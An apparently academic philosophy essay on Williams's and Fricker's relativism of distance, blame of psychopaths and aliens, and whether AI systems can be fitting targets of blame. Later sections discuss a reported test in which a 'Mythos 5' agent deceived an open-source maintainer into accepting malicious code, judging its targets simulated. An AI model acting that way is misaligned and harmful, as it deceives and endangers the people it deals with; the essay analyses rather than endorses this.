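For Williams, an outlook is a real option for a group if they could live by it in their actual circumstances without losing their grip on reality or deceiving themselves on a large scale, and could make sense of the change to it afterwards. Admiring the outlook or acting it out is not enough. His examples of outlooks that are not real options today are those of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai. A man today can buy samurai armour and learn to use the sword, but he has no lord to serve, and nobody around him would recognise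 his rank. Williams allowed that whether an outlook is a real option is a matter of degree.

Williams held that when a confrontation is only notional, words such as "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" do not properly apply, and "no judgments are made". Miranda Fricker's *Styles of Moral Relativism* traces this view to his book's opening question, how one should live. On her reading, Williams thought the main purpose of appraisal is to help people decide how to live and what to do about others who live differently. No such decision depends on what anyone now thinks of the samurai. Williams also disliked the moralism of condemning everyone in history by one standard, and compared it to imagining oneself as Kant at the court of King Arthur, disapproving of its injustices.

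He thought that moral knowledge changes with ways of life. Much of it depends on what philosophers call thick concepts, such as brutality or cowardice, which both describe and evaluate an act. In Fricker's example, the Elizabethans could know that their queen was chaste, and this was moral knowledge because they considered chastity a virtue. People who no longer consider it a virtue can know only that Elizabeth met the standard of her day.

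Slavery in ancient Greece is a harder example. Williams argued that most free Greeks did not think slavery was just. They thought it was necessary, and terrible luck for the enslaved, so the question of its justice hardly came up. Fricker interprets him as saying that people today may call Greek slavery unjust, brutal or cruel, but that it is senseless to insist that the Greeks should have seen it as we do. This position is more attractive than the one Williams officially stated. If no judgements are made across a notional confrontation, people today should not be able to call Greek slavery "brutal" or "cruel" either, unless he made an exception for those words.

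### Justice and human sacrifice

Williams made an exception only for justice. He argued that a whole society can be called just or unjust, and that our ideas of social justice have recognisable roots in the past. He added that one can assess a society's justice without "the unhelpful question of whether anyone was to blame". Fricker thinks the exception is ad hoc, because many other moral concepts also developed from earlier versions. If the history of our idea of justice makes it proper to call an ancient society unjust, it is hard to see why we shouldn't also call an ancient punishment cruel.

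Williams's remark about blame fits with something he wrote about human sacrifice. He imagined people from a culture that does not allow it visiting a culture that does. The visitors are horrified, and he denied that their horror must come from misunderstanding the ritual. They can see that someone is deliberately killing a captive, and that is enough to make them hostile to the practice. He then added in brackets, "It does not follow that they have to blame anyone: that is another question."

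The two cultures in this example exist at the same time, so appraisal is appropriate, but Williams still left open whether blame is. The visitors could try to stop the killings and call them horrific without resenting the priest. Fricker suspects that Williams's real worry about judging the past was blame, and that he restricted appraisal in general because he assumed it has little point where blame has none. Her conjecture rests on a few passing remarks, but it would explain why he found justice easier to apply to the past than other concepts.

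### Fricker's objections

Many present-day outlooks also fail Williams's demanding test for a real option. Fricker doubts, for example, that a group of Western liberals could truly take on the moral outlook of a Yemeni village rather than just play at it. Williams's test therefore conflicts with his claim that all confrontations between cultures today are real ones, which he made because he wanted to allow people to appraise one another across cultures.

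The test also excludes more of the past than he intended. He did not claim that we can't judge the Victorians, yet few people now could sincerely come to believe that women should not vote, or feel shame at showing their ankles. If we can't adopt the Victorian outlook, we can adopt hardly any earlier one, so the test fails to separate the remote past from the recent past.

Practical involvement, another possible criterion for drawing the line, separates the present from the past but does not distinguish one part of the past from another. Williams said that we have to decide what to do about people who are alive now, whereas the past is not within our causal reach. We can do nothing about either the Victorians or Bronze Age chiefs.

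Fricker's more basic objection is that the possibility of conversion has no clear bearing on whether appraisal is apt. Judging what people did requires knowing what they were doing and what it meant at the time, and a historian can know this without being able to live as her subjects did. Williams could reply that appraisal with no bearing on how to live is idle. But people also appraise the past to understand it and to understand how their own values came about. Someone who reads Aristotle and talks only about his defence of slavery is tiresome because she has missed everything else in Aristotle, but her judgement of the slavery may still be sound.

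Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, defends Williams by reinterpreting what he meant by an outlook, and argues that Fricker's criticisms can be overcome. Much depends on what counts as an outlook, because a different account could change which societies pass the test. But a new account would still have to explain why passing the test matters.

Ordinary opinion may be closer to Williams's view than Fricker's is. *Relativism of Distance* (Gaitán and Viciana 2018) cites recent psychological research showing that people are commonly relativists about those who are distant in time or space. This research is evidence of how people judge, but it doesn't settle whether they are right to judge that way.

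### The relativism of blame

Fricker proposes dropping the limit on appraisal and keeping a limit on blame. She starts from the principle that we can properly blame people only for what we could reasonably have expected them not to do. Sometimes a person's place in history prevents them from having a moral thought that is obvious to later generations. Fricker holds that blame is inappropriate if the act or omission is "owing to a structurally caused inability to form the requisite moral thought", a condition she calls the relativism of blame. By "structural" she means, roughly, historical or cultural.

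Fricker's main example is a schoolmaster from some decades ago who regularly caned boys. He took no pleasure in it and did not overdo it. Like almost everyone at the time, he believed, without deceiving himself, that caning was a proper part of discipline, perhaps even good for the boys. People now regard it as assault. Fricker holds that they are right and that what he did was morally bad, but that blaming him would be a mistake, because he had no reason to see his actions that way within the routine moral thinking of his day.

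Suppose that a colleague of his, at a time when a few people had begun to object, saw that caning was brutal but carried on. He knew better, so one can blame him, although his less perceptive colleagues escape blame for doing the same thing. It may seem unfair that he is worse off for having had the insight. Fricker accepts this, and adds that there may be strong mitigating factors. The school expected him to cane boys, he might have lost his job if he had refused, and nobody had taught him another way to keep order. These facts could reduce the blame he deserves to almost nothing, but he would still be the kind of agent whom one can blame for this.

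Fricker thinks a teacher who canes boys today is blameworthy even if he cannot see what is wrong with it, because everyone around him can see it and so his ignorance is personal.

Some historical figures can still be blamed under this condition. Fricker is willing to blame Henry VIII for having Anne Boleyn put to death, since many Tudors could see something wrong with killing a wife because she had disappointed her husband. What blaming the dead could achieve is a separate question.

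Establishing what a society's routine thinking was also takes care. Medieval samurai are said to have tested new swords by cutting down a randomly chosen passer-by, and this is often cited to show how much morality can differ between cultures. The philosophers Mary Midgley and Michele Moody-Adams, whose arguments Fricker takes up, point out that the passers-by are unlikely to have agreed. A custom may survive because its victims are too weak to stop it, and someone who infers from the custom that the whole society approved is relying on the samurai's view alone. Few people would infer from the Mafia's practices that the society around it approves of them. If travellers and their families could see that the killings were wrong, the samurai presumably could have seen it too, and Fricker's condition would not excuse them.

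### Structural and personal ignorance

This account depends heavily on the distinction between structural and personal ignorance, which Fricker admits is vague. She mentions a teenager who grows up on a housing estate dominated by gangs. If the gang counts as a culture, it may excuse some of his moral ignorance, but if it is only bad company, it doesn't. She regards this as a moral question with no settled answer.

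A more troubling case is a schoolmaster who canes boys today because his own teachers beat him and taught him to think it normal. Fricker calls his ignorance personal, and therefore blameworthy, though possibly tragic. But he had no more control over his upbringing than the earlier schoolmaster had over when he was born.

Gideon Rosen, a philosopher who has argued that ignorance excuses a wide range of wrongs, would treat the two men alike. As Fricker describes his view, an agent who deliberates earnestly, takes care and does not ignore evidence is not to blame for acting on even a terrible conclusion, because he has done all that anyone can ask. Rosen applies this to President Truman's decision to bomb Hiroshima. He allows that Truman may have weighed the competing considerations wrongly, but thinks that he is not culpable if he reviewed them honestly. On Fricker's account, if Truman judged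 badly, he is to blame for acting on that judgement, however hard he tried to reach a good one, unless his time or culture prevented him from seeing what was wrong.

Rosen and Fricker agree that people are not to blame for what they do out of blameless ignorance, but disagree about when ignorance is blameless. Fricker thinks Rosen is trying to keep luck out of blame, whereas she accepts that bad luck can affect what people are to blame for. This is hard to reconcile with her starting point. If the earlier schoolmaster escapes blame because he could not have seen the point, the one whose teachers beat him should escape it too, if he really couldn't see it either. She would do better to stress the word "reasonably". People can reasonably expect a teacher to know what every other teacher knows, whether or not this particular man is able to learn it. This would explain her verdicts, but blame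 would then depend on a shared standard and not only on what the individual could do. Rosen's view is more consistent about ability, but it has the uncomfortable result that a conscientious fanatic may be entirely blameless.

### Moral-epistemic disappointment

There is also a stage when people are discussing a new moral idea but it has not yet become routine. Imagine the schoolmaster a few years later, when critics of caning are getting a hearing and he complacently ignores them. Fricker still would not blame him, but she thinks he has shown a failure of moral imagination, and that we can respond with what she calls moral-epistemic disappointment. Like blame, this is a criticism of a particular person for particular acts, but it stops short of blame.

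People can feel this disappointment about themselves. After he retires, the schoolmaster may come to see caning as the critics did and be disappointed that it took him so long, without thinking he was wicked. Fricker places this feeling between self-blame and agent-regret, the feeling of someone who has done harm through no fault of their own.

It is hard to say how widely available an idea must be before we can be disappointed in someone for missing it. One boy may have protested that the master had no right to beat him, or ten may have. Fricker offers no threshold and expects people to keep disagreeing about particular cases. They would at least be disagreeing about a historical question, which is how easily the master could have had the thought himself.

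### How AI systems differ from people of the past

Williams and Fricker were writing about human beings, so we can only infer what their arguments imply about AI systems. As with the samurai, nobody could take up an AI agent's way of existing. A person cannot run as many copies at once, or begin and end with a task. Taken literally, Williams's test implies that the agent's outlook (if it has one) is not a real option for us, and that we should withhold appraisal from it as well as blame. We could not then call the Mythos 5 agent deceptive, although its deception was what the maintainer of the open-source project most needed to know about. This seems to be another reason to agree with Fricker that the possibility of conversion is the wrong test.

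Williams's reasons for the test lead to the opposite result. He thought appraisal loses its point when nothing practical depends on it, but a great deal depends on how people appraise AI systems. A maintainer has to decide whether to accept code from agents, and a company has to decide whether to release a model. These systems are our contemporaries, so it is, in Williams's sense, "too late" for relativism about them.

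Future generations may be a closer parallel to AI systems than the samurai. Williams thought that our confrontation with their values is purely notional, but that we have some responsibility for those values because we can try to fix them in advance or refuse to. He considered this the only such case. AI developers now seem to be in a similar position, with much more control over a model's values than anyone has over those of their remote descendants. However, this supports only appraisal, and whether to blame anyone is another question, as Williams said about human sacrifice.

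On Fricker's account, whether we can blame people of the distant past depends partly on which moral ideas were available to them. A Bronze Age chief may never have come across the idea that a captive has a claim to mercy. Language models, however, are trained on vast amounts of human writing that is full of our moral concepts, including complaints about lies and arguments about fairness. Some of this writing is old, and some no doubt defends caning, but a model that is also trained on criticisms of caning is like a schoolmaster who lives after attitudes to it changed. The idea that one should not trick strangers into accepting malicious code is very routine, and Mythos 5 could often say, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. It is therefore hard to excuse Mythos 5 on the grounds that its time kept it ignorant.

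There may be exceptions, since people are still working out what an AI agent owes the strangers it deals with, such as whether it should volunteer that it is not human. Where there is no routine answer yet, Fricker's view would support disappointment at most. But the agent's conduct towards the maintainer was not a borderline case like this.

A better excuse is that the model had no say in how its values were formed. Its makers chose what to train it on and which behaviour to reward. Their choices resemble a structural cause because they were made before the model could assess anything and they affect every copy of it. But Fricker does not excuse everyone whose formation was beyond their control, as the case of the man beaten at school shows, and there is some reason to class the model with him. In Anthropic's replays, other models began the attack far less often. If those models learned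 from broadly similar writing, the fault seems peculiar to one model rather than a limit on what any model of its time could think.

The comparison with the schoolmaster is not exact, though, because he has had years to learn from his colleagues, whereas developers largely settle a model's dispositions before release. Fricker's distinction was already vague for a boy brought up among gangs, and it may not clearly apply to something a company designed.

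Even with a structural cause, Fricker's condition applies only if that cause left the agent unable to form the moral thought. If training left Mythos 5 able to form the thought but little moved by it, the condition does not apply. Mythos 5 would then be less like the earlier schoolmaster than like the husband who knows that his wife is unhappy and doesn't care.

Gilbert Harman, another relativist, argued that one can say a person morally ought to have acted differently only if that person shares the relevant motives with the speaker. He thought we therefore cannot say this of Hitler, only that the Holocaust ought not to have happened. Fricker finds this absurd. She suggests that a better version of Harman's view would ask whether the relevant moral ideas were available to the person, as they were to Hitler, who had encountered the usual precepts against hatred and mass murder. By that standard,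 an AI system with motives unlike ours could still be blamed if it had those ideas.

But it is uncertain whether an AI system has moral ideas in the sense that Fricker needs. She describes an excuse for agents whom others could otherwise blame, and the Bronze Age chief was surely such an agent. Whatever he thought about captives, he could resent an insult and be ashamed of deserting an ally, so he understood what it is to wrong someone. A language model has far more of our moral vocabulary than he did, but its fluency does not show that it understands wrongdoing as he did, or that anything matters to it.

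## Psychopaths and imagined aliens as test cases

Some people speak fluently about morality although it seems to mean nothing to them. In *Psychopathy, Moral Reasons, and Responsibility*, Ramirez recounts the case of Frank, one of the patients whom the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley called psychopaths in *The Mask of Sanity* (1941). Frank was intelligent, but Cleckley thought that goodness, evil and love meant as little to him as colours do to the colour-blind. Frank could "repeat the words and say glibly that he understands", and nobody could get him to realise that he didn't.

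Psychopaths interest philosophers because they can reason about how to get what they want but do not treat other people's suffering as a reason to act differently. If a psychopath's victim can properly resent him, an agent can be blameworthy without being able to understand why its act was wrong. If not, an agent must have some moral understanding to be blameworthy.

The psychopath in these arguments is simpler than any real one. Philosophers stipulate that he is generally rational but cannot see another person's pain as a reason not to cause it. Clinicians use Robert Hare's Psychopathy Checklist, scoring 20 traits from 0 to 2 after a long interview and a review of the person's history. In North America they diagnose psychopathy at 30 points out of 40. Meyer (2016), in *Flavors of Responsibility*, points out that people can reach 30 in different ways. One person may be callous but controlled,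 and another impulsive but capable of some remorse. Conclusions about the philosophers' psychopath therefore apply to real psychopaths only as far as they resemble him.

### Cruel but not accountable

In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), David Shoemaker used the psychopath to test his three senses of responsibility. He concluded that a psychopath's acts are attributable to him because they reflect what he values, however shallowly he values it. The psychopath is also answerable, because he often acts for reasons and others can ask him what they were. But Shoemaker denied that he is accountable. Holding someone to account means sanctioning him, if only by showing resentment, and the sanction communicates a demand. The basic moral demand is to be sensitive to other people's interests, and that demand "is simply lost on the psychopath" (quoted in Meyer). On this view,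 his victims can correctly call him cruel and despise him for it, but they have no grounds for resentment. Gary Watson took a similar position in 2011, arguing that psychopaths lack the capacity for mutual recognition that moral demands presuppose.

Shoemaker later became less sure about the first two verdicts. In his 2015 book *Responsibility from the Margins*, he held that an answerable agent must be able to say why he did one thing *instead of* another. A man who cannot see his victim's pain as a reason to hold back cannot compare it with his reasons for going ahead. Shoemaker also wondered whether someone who cares about nothing for long has enough of a character for his acts to express. He eventually decided that we can still call psychopaths cruel. Meyer agrees, but for a different reason, arguing that the callousness behind a psychopath's choices is stable even if the particular choices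 are arbitrary.

In *Responsibility from the Margins*, Shoemaker keeps his verdict on accountability and gives a fuller reason for it. According to Talbert's (2016) review of the book, Shoemaker thinks the relevant kind of anger demands that the offender take up the injured person's point of view and appreciate what he has done to her. Only someone capable of empathy can do that.

### Whether indifference is already ill will

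Matthew Talbert, T. M. Scanlon and Angela Smith all think that if someone's act shows he is cruel, that is enough for others to hold him accountable and resent the act.

Talbert's argument starts from the psychopath's ability to reason. Suppose a psychopath wants a beer, treats this as a reason to rob a shop, and goes ahead even though he foresees that he will hurt the shopkeeper. We can then attribute to him the judgement that the shopkeeper's pain is no reason to stop. He can't form the more sophisticated judgement that the shopkeeper lacks moral standing, because he doesn't understand what moral standing is. Talbert thinks the simpler judgement is disrespectful enough to justify resentment.

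Meyer objects that psychopaths probably make no such judgement, since they never consider what other people are worth. But Talbert means a judgement implicit in what the psychopath knowingly does, and a person can treat something as unimportant without asking whether it is. A harder question for Talbert is whether such an implicit judgement amounts to ill will or only redescribes the fact that the psychopath knew what he was doing and wasn't deterred.

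Smith (2012), in a reply that shares the title *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, argues against the general distinction between answerability and accountability, without discussing psychopaths. Shoemaker had illustrated the distinction with two stories about a married couple, George and Martha. In the first, George gives Martha carnations every anniversary although she dislikes them and has dropped hints, and she is quietly disappointed. In the second, he has several affairs, and she swings a golf club at him. Shoemaker thinks she holds him answerable in the first story and accountable in the second. Smith replies that George is responsible in the same way in both, and that Martha is angrier in the second because he has done something worse. Martha could eventually lose her temper about the carnations too, without any change in George.

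Smith thinks that all moral responses, from disappointment to indignation, presuppose that it makes sense to ask the agent to justify himself. If she is right, Shoemaker cannot hold, as he did in 2011, that the psychopath is answerable but not accountable. He could avoid the problem by denying that the psychopath is answerable in moral matters, which is roughly the view he held by 2015. But Talbert (2018), in *Judgmental Alternatives, Empathy, and Moral Responsibility*, argues that Shoemaker has weaker grounds than he supposes for the abilities he requires for each kind of responsibility.

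The three allies disagree about what blame is. Smith thinks it always contains at least an implicit demand for justification, while Scanlon, as she notes, had moved away from this idea by 2008. The psychopath is therefore an easier case for Scanlon than for Smith, who has to say that it makes sense to demand a justification from someone who could never give a moral one. She might reply that we can at least ask him what he thought justified the robbery, and that "I wanted a beer" is an answer even though it is a terrible justification.

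### Nelkin and the one-eyed monster

Dana Nelkin, in "Psychopaths, Incorrigible Racists, and the Faces of Responsibility" (2015), denies that psychopaths are even cruel. She thinks disrespect is more than a lack of respect, and that a person can disregard a moral claim only if he can recognise it.

Nelkin supports this with Watson's invented creature, Psychlops. It can judge that something is tasty and that this is a reason to eat it, but it can make no other kind of practical judgement. If it eats a man, its behaviour implies that his death does not matter. Yet Psychlops seems too simple to be malicious, though it is ferocious, like a shark. Nelkin doubts that a psychopath can show any more ill will than Psychlops, since he too cannot see other people's interests as reasons.

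Talbert (2021) answers in *Psychopaths and Symmetry* that psychopaths differ from us much less than the imagined aliens do. They live among other people as colleagues, competitors and relatives, and they judge many kinds of reasons. Some of them enjoy causing pain, and they can oppose another person's aims simply because the aims are hers. Watson himself thought these differences from the aliens were enough to make psychopaths cruel, though not accountable.

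The differences are real but not obviously relevant. Nelkin can say that the psychopath has a far richer mental life than Psychlops but still lacks the one ability that matters. Enjoyment of another person's pain is probably Talbert's best evidence, because someone who enjoys the pain has noticed it. Even this does not persuade Nelkin, who compares it with enjoying another person's pleasure.

Nelkin imagines a psychopath who likes beer, cigarettes, car chases and seeing other people have a good time. He may even like being the cause of their enjoyment. But she thinks he is not kind, because he doesn't treat their interests as reasons and so does nothing for their sake. By the same reasoning, his taking pleasure in someone's pain should not count as cruelty.

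Talbert suspects that the beer and cigarettes are prejudicing the reader. He instead imagines a man who enjoys opera and good wine, and who likes giving other people pleasures that turn out to be good for them. We would want more from a husband or a close friend, but this is close to what we hope for from strangers. When a stranger helps us and says "No need to thank me; it was my pleasure", believing him does not stop us from being grateful. Talbert concludes that something like gratitude is appropriate towards this man, even if "kind" is not quite the right word for him, and that something like resentment is appropriate towards the ordinary psychopath.

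But most strangers who say it was a pleasure also care about the person they helped, and this may be why we remain grateful. If we learned that the man would have enjoyed watching us drown just as much, our gratitude would probably fade.

### Having an ability and using it

Talbert has a stronger reply, which compares a psychopath with an ordinary wrongdoer. He imagines that each knowingly injures someone to get what they want, without stopping to ask whether this is justified. They act for the same reasons, but only the ordinary wrongdoer could have seen that the act was wrong. Talbert doubts that this unused ability can by itself determine whether the victim may resent the wrongdoer.

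Nelkin explains what is special about moral indifference by describing someone who is aware of a moral fact and still doesn't care. Talbert points out that the first wrongdoer doesn't fit this description, because he wasn't aware of the moral fact either. If blame requires this sort of indifference, it requires actual moral understanding at the time of the act. Most people who behave badly without noticing would then escape serious blame, and Nelkin doesn't want to exempt so many.

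This is a good objection to the claim that an unused ability turns a lack of respect into disrespect. However, the ability might matter for another reason. Miranda Fricker's account of blaming people of the past is based on what others could reasonably have expected of them, and it is reasonable to expect people to notice what they are able to notice. A defender of Nelkin's verdict could say that this expectation is reasonable for the first wrongdoer but not for the psychopath. The defence would then depend on whether the demand is fair, and would no longer need to show that the psychopath's act expressed nothing bad.

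Part of the disagreement is about the word "resentment". Many philosophers hold that emotions represent their objects, as fear represents something as dangerous. If resentment represents the offender as someone who could have recognised the moral reasons, it does not fit the psychopath. Talbert prefers a simpler account, on which resentment represents another person as having intentionally treated me, without justification, in a way I did not deserve. He adds that even if resentment strictly speaking requires more, there is a closely related emotion that doesn't. This makes his view harder to refute, but it also lets Nelkin and Shoemaker accept the related emotion and still deny that feeling it amounts to holding anyone to account.

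### Failing to understand or failing to care

So far the psychopath's incapacity has been stipulated. In *The Selves and the Shoemaker*, Finlay (2011) asks what the incapacity is. The paper replies to another in which Shoemaker argued that psychopaths' emotional deficits make them insensitive to moral reasons, and therefore not morally responsible.

Finlay presents Shoemaker with a dilemma. If psychopaths understand what other people feel but do not share the feeling, it is hard to see why they would be unaware of the reasons those feelings provide. They would know the reasons but be unmoved by them, which seems too easy a way to escape blame. If psychopaths do not understand other people's feelings, they could be unable to recognize some moral reasons. That might well exempt them from blame, but Shoemaker had attributed to them only a failure to share feelings.

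Finlay thinks the evidence favours the view that psychopaths lack understanding. They do badly on some tests of recognising emotions, and they often give the wrong reasons for correct moral verdicts. Shoemaker replied in correspondence that they may be like people blind from birth, who know that grass is green but not what green looks like. Finlay accepts that this might explain their insensitivity, but says it would still be a gap in understanding.

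Finlay concludes that whether a psychopath is morally responsible depends on the particular act. A psychopath who does not know the facts that make his act wrong has an excuse. If he knows them, has no excusing false belief and is just indifferent, he is morally responsible. But by this Finlay means only that others may properly judge that he did wrong and has a bad character. Shoemaker already allowed an appraisal of this kind, that psychopaths are cruel. Finlay is more doubtful about punishing psychopaths, because their lack of fear and foresight may mean that they could never have avoided crime altogether. He concedes that this does not show they were unable to avoid any particular crime.

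Experiments on psychopaths' moral knowledge have not settled the matter. Much of the debate concerns a test of whether people distinguish moral rules from conventional ones. Children as young as three say that talking in class is all right if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong even with the teacher's permission. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2014) describes how James Blair gave this kind of test to a small group of imprisoned psychopaths in 1995. They tended to say that breaking any of the rules was wrong even if the authorities allowed it. Blair suggested that they did not see the distinction and were trying to look reformed.

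In 2012 Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl removed this incentive by telling offenders that exactly half of the acts on a list were wrong regardless of the rules. Offenders with high psychopathy scores sorted the acts as well as the others. Levy objects that the researchers asked offenders what normal people would think, so they needed to know only how others use moral language. Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in the answers, and offenders who scored higher on the emotional part of the psychopathy checklist did worse.

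An older study makes Levy's interpretation more plausible. Meyer reports that in 1951 Simon and colleagues gave moral dilemmas to young women with strong psychopathic traits. The women's answers were unusual when they wrote their own, but not when they chose from a list. This suggests that they had learned what people approve of but could not work it out for themselves. But Meyer also cites a review by Schaich Borg and Sinnott-Armstrong (2013), who found no good evidence that psychopaths have severe defects in moral cognition and thought the problem might lie in emotion and motivation instead. If so, many real psychopaths are closer to Finlay's man who knows and doesn't care than to the psychopath philosophers imagine.

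### Psychopaths and the future

Levy argues that psychopaths deserve less blame even if they know what morality requires. He thinks that blame should depend partly on what an agent intended and which reasons the agent knowingly set aside, and that some psychopaths cannot intend the worst kinds of harm.

Levy's argument depends on mental time travel, the ability to relive one's past and imagine one's own future from the inside. Roughly, Levy argues that a person is a being who sees herself as persisting over time, with plans and projects of her own. Killing or injuring a person is especially serious because it interferes with those plans. Intending this kind of harm requires understanding what it is to have such a life, which in turn requires mental time travel. Some psychopaths are bad at mental time travel, so Levy concludes that they cannot fully intend such harm, and that what they do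 to people is closer to what others do when they hurt an animal.

Levy's evidence includes a prisoner who said he intended to become a chef, a surgeon, a pilot and an architect, although he was qualified for none of these. Another said that the man he had murdered had "learned a hard lesson about life", as if the victim were still alive to apply it. Levy also cites research linking a callous style with feeling stuck in the present, but acknowledges that the researchers did not study psychopaths directly.

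How much follows from this is uncertain. Someone who plans his own life badly may still know that other people make plans. One of Levy's own examples is a man who conned and robbed vulnerable elderly women, and it is hard to see how he could have done so without some idea of their hopes or fears. Levy accepts that psychopaths who succeed in business may have little or no such deficit, and that the others have it to different degrees. His conclusion is also about how much blame psychopaths deserve. Even if a psychopath's violence towards a person expressed no more than cruelty to a dog does, people would still be indignant about it.

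### Aliens and other outsiders

Psychopaths have a disadvantage as test cases because people can easily take them to be ill, and pity for someone with a disorder may affect whether we judge them blameworthy. An imagined alien might lack the same moral understanding without having anything wrong with it. Talbert's reply to Shoemaker, *Accountability, Aliens, and Psychopaths* (2012), discusses both kinds of agent.

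Suppose an alien drains a reservoir to cool its ship. It reasons well and knows that the villagers downstream will go thirsty and be furious. It can predict everything they will say, but it cannot see their thirst as a reason to leave the water alone. On Shoemaker's theory, the villagers could call the alien ruthless but could not properly hold it to account. On Talbert's theory, they could resent it, because it knew what it was doing to them and treated this as unimportant. By Nelkin's reasoning, it would not even be ruthless in the sense that implies a moral vice.

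The alien is harder to excuse because it is healthy, but its health does not change what it can understand. If readers are more inclined to resent the alien than the psychopath, that may be because they are reluctant to blame psychopaths partly out of pity.

Levy instead puts a human being in the outsider's place. He imagines an anthropologist living in a foreign community whose moral rules she knows but does not accept. When she breaks one of them, her act expresses little that deserves blame, apart from her willingness to upset her hosts, which Levy asks the reader to set aside. He then imagines a psychopath in a slave-owning society who does not help to hunt down an escaped slave. No one today would blame him for breaking his society's rule. Levy argues that breaking a real moral rule looks the same to the psychopath, so his ignorance seems to excuse him there too.

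Talbert can reply that blame need not concern the psychopath's attitude to rules. When the psychopath breaks someone's arm, he treats her pain as unimportant, but he does not treat anyone's pain this way when he stays at home during the hunt. The two acts express different attitudes toward others, even if he sees both as merely forbidden. Levy's comparison is more persuasive if blame has to address the offender in terms that he could accept.

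### Anger without a hearer

Shoemaker thinks blaming a psychopath has no communicative point. Talbert answers that much ordinary blame has no such point either. A torturer or a Mafioso may be so committed to his way of life that his victims expect nothing from reproaching him, yet their anger still seems appropriate. People also blame the dead, who cannot reply. Talbert infers that a kind of anger, or an aspect of it, is a fitting response to another intelligent being's unjustifiable cruelty, whether or not that being could take part in a moral conversation.

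Blame of this sort is a form of protest. When a psychopath injures a woman, his action implies that her injury does not matter, and she blames him by rejecting that idea. She can do this without expecting him to understand her or even hear her protest.

If Talbert is right, Watson's account of blame as incipient communication describes only one kind of blame. Watson and Stephen Darwall could no longer explain exemptions just by the target's inability to understand a demand, because an agent exempt from demands might still be open to protest. But protest theorists must then explain exemptions another way. They do not want to protest against Psychlops, and Talbert can say that it judges too few kinds of reasons. It is less clear what he should say about a bright six-year-old, who judges many kinds of reasons.

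The examples also don't fully support Talbert's conclusion, because a blamer may expect no answer from someone who could give one. Shoemaker can say that the Mafioso has a dormant capacity for empathy, and that the dead man was able to see what was wrong with his act when he did it. Defenders of address can therefore drop the expectation of a reply and still require that the target have, or once have had, the ability to understand. The psychopath never had that ability, so to include him Talbert has to claim that it isn't necessary, and for that he has to rely mainly on the judgement that deliberate cruelty is enough.

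Ramirez takes a position between the two. He holds that psychopaths are not morally responsible, but that their choices express values which can merit hatred, scorn and even punishment. This preserves much of what victims feel, but not the thought that the psychopath could have given them something he did not.

### How AI systems differ from psychopaths and aliens

An AI agent like the one in the UK AI Security Institute's test resembles a psychopath in one way, since it could state that an attack would harm real people and then carry it out, but its command of moral language is better than Frank's. The women in the 1951 study did worse when they had to write their own answers, and Meyer says psychopaths eventually betray themselves in long moral conversations. A language model can discuss a dilemma at length and give the reasons a thoughtful person would give.

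This is weaker evidence of understanding than it would be in a human. Levy distinguishes moral knowledge from knowledge of how people use moral language. A language model becomes fluent by learning to predict what people write, so it could do very well on all the tests described above with only the second kind of knowledge, though this does not show that it lacks the first. Researchers can also study psychopaths using evidence other than what they say. David Lykken, for instance, measured people's skin conductivity when he told them they were about to get an electric shock, and found that psychopaths showed much less anxiety than others. Researchers have no agreed equivalent for an AI system, which has no skin and belongs to no species whose normal reactions could serve as a comparison.

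Whether an AI system cares about anything is also in dispute. The robber clearly wants his beer and the imagined alien wants to cool its ship. Their indifference to their victims is striking because other things matter to them. If nothing matters to an AI system, calling it indifferent to the people it harms is misleading, and Finlay's two options, failing to understand and failing to care, may both misdescribe it. Talbert's argument is no easier to apply. An AI agent weighs far more kinds of considerations than Psychlops does, at least in the text it produces, but Talbert also relies on the psychopath's ability to stand behind the pain he causes, and it is hard to say what would count as an AI system standing behind anything.

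The Mythos 5 agent habitually concluded that its targets were simulated, which also makes it a poor match for the psychopath the philosophers describe. A psychopath would not have needed this conclusion, because real people's pain would not have given him a reason to stop. The agent may have had some concern for real people, or it may only have reproduced a way of reasoning common in human writing.

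Finally, developers shape an AI system's dispositions on purpose. Psychopaths don't choose their condition, and usually nobody else chooses it for them, while an alien's motives would presumably have developed without a designer. On Talbert's view, this difference should not affect whether the system itself is open to blame, because blame depends on the judgement an act expresses, not on the origin of that judgement. But the difference does make any exemption from blame less permanent, because developers can retrain or replace a model within months, whereas psychopathy appears to be very hard to treat. A later model may be able to understand a demand that the earlier one could not.

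## Whether an AI system can be a fitting target of blame

An AI system could understand a demand only if it were an agent, something that acts and does not merely have effects. The philosopher Christian List set a low bar for this. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, adopt his three conditions for being an intentional agent in a minimal sense:

- It has representational states, which encode its "beliefs" about how things are.
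- It has motivational states, which encode its "desires" or "goals".
- It can interact with its surroundings on the basis of these states, pursuing its goals in line with its beliefs.

A delivery robot that keeps a map of the pavement, has a destination and steers round a pushchair plausibly meets all three conditions for agency. So does the agent in the UK AI Security Institute's test. Altehenger and Menges assume that many existing systems are agents in this sense, but do not attribute emotions, consciousness or self-awareness to them.

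### Why minimal agency is not enough

A two-year-old who throws her bowl on the floor to bring her father back into the room also meets the conditions for minimal agency, as does a dog that waits for its owner to turn away before it takes a sausage. Altehenger and Menges point out that toddlers, psychopaths and many animals are minimal agents, yet it is at least an open question whether any of them can be blameworthy. Philosophers who doubt that anyone deserves blame also accept that people are agents. Derk Pereboom, for example, argues that luck and determinism rule out the kind of agency that deserving blame requires, but he does not deny that people act on their beliefs and desires.

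*Robot Responsibility and Moral Community* (Gogoshin, 2021) reports that List thinks a responsible agent must also be able to make normative judgements about its options and respond to them correctly, get the information it needs for those judgements, and control which option it takes. A two-year-old fails the first condition. List thinks a company can meet it through a compliance department or an ethics committee, and he sees no reason in principle why an AI system could not meet it too.

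In the institute's test, staff had switched off the safety classifiers, which work a little like a company's compliance department. If the classifiers were part of the system's capacity for normative judgement, the staff removed some of that capacity before the agent did anything wrong. In that case the agent seems to have a partial excuse, as a company would if outsiders had locked its compliance department out of the building. If the classifiers were not part of the system, whether it is a fitting target of blame depends on how well the model judges by itself.

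List's conditions do not include caring about anyone or recognising anyone's right to complain. Those who think a target of blame must do either of these will consider his conditions insufficient.

### The case for the objective attitude

In *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, Tollon (2022) argues that people should take the objective attitude to AI systems in all three senses of responsibility. He considers them exempt, not merely excused.

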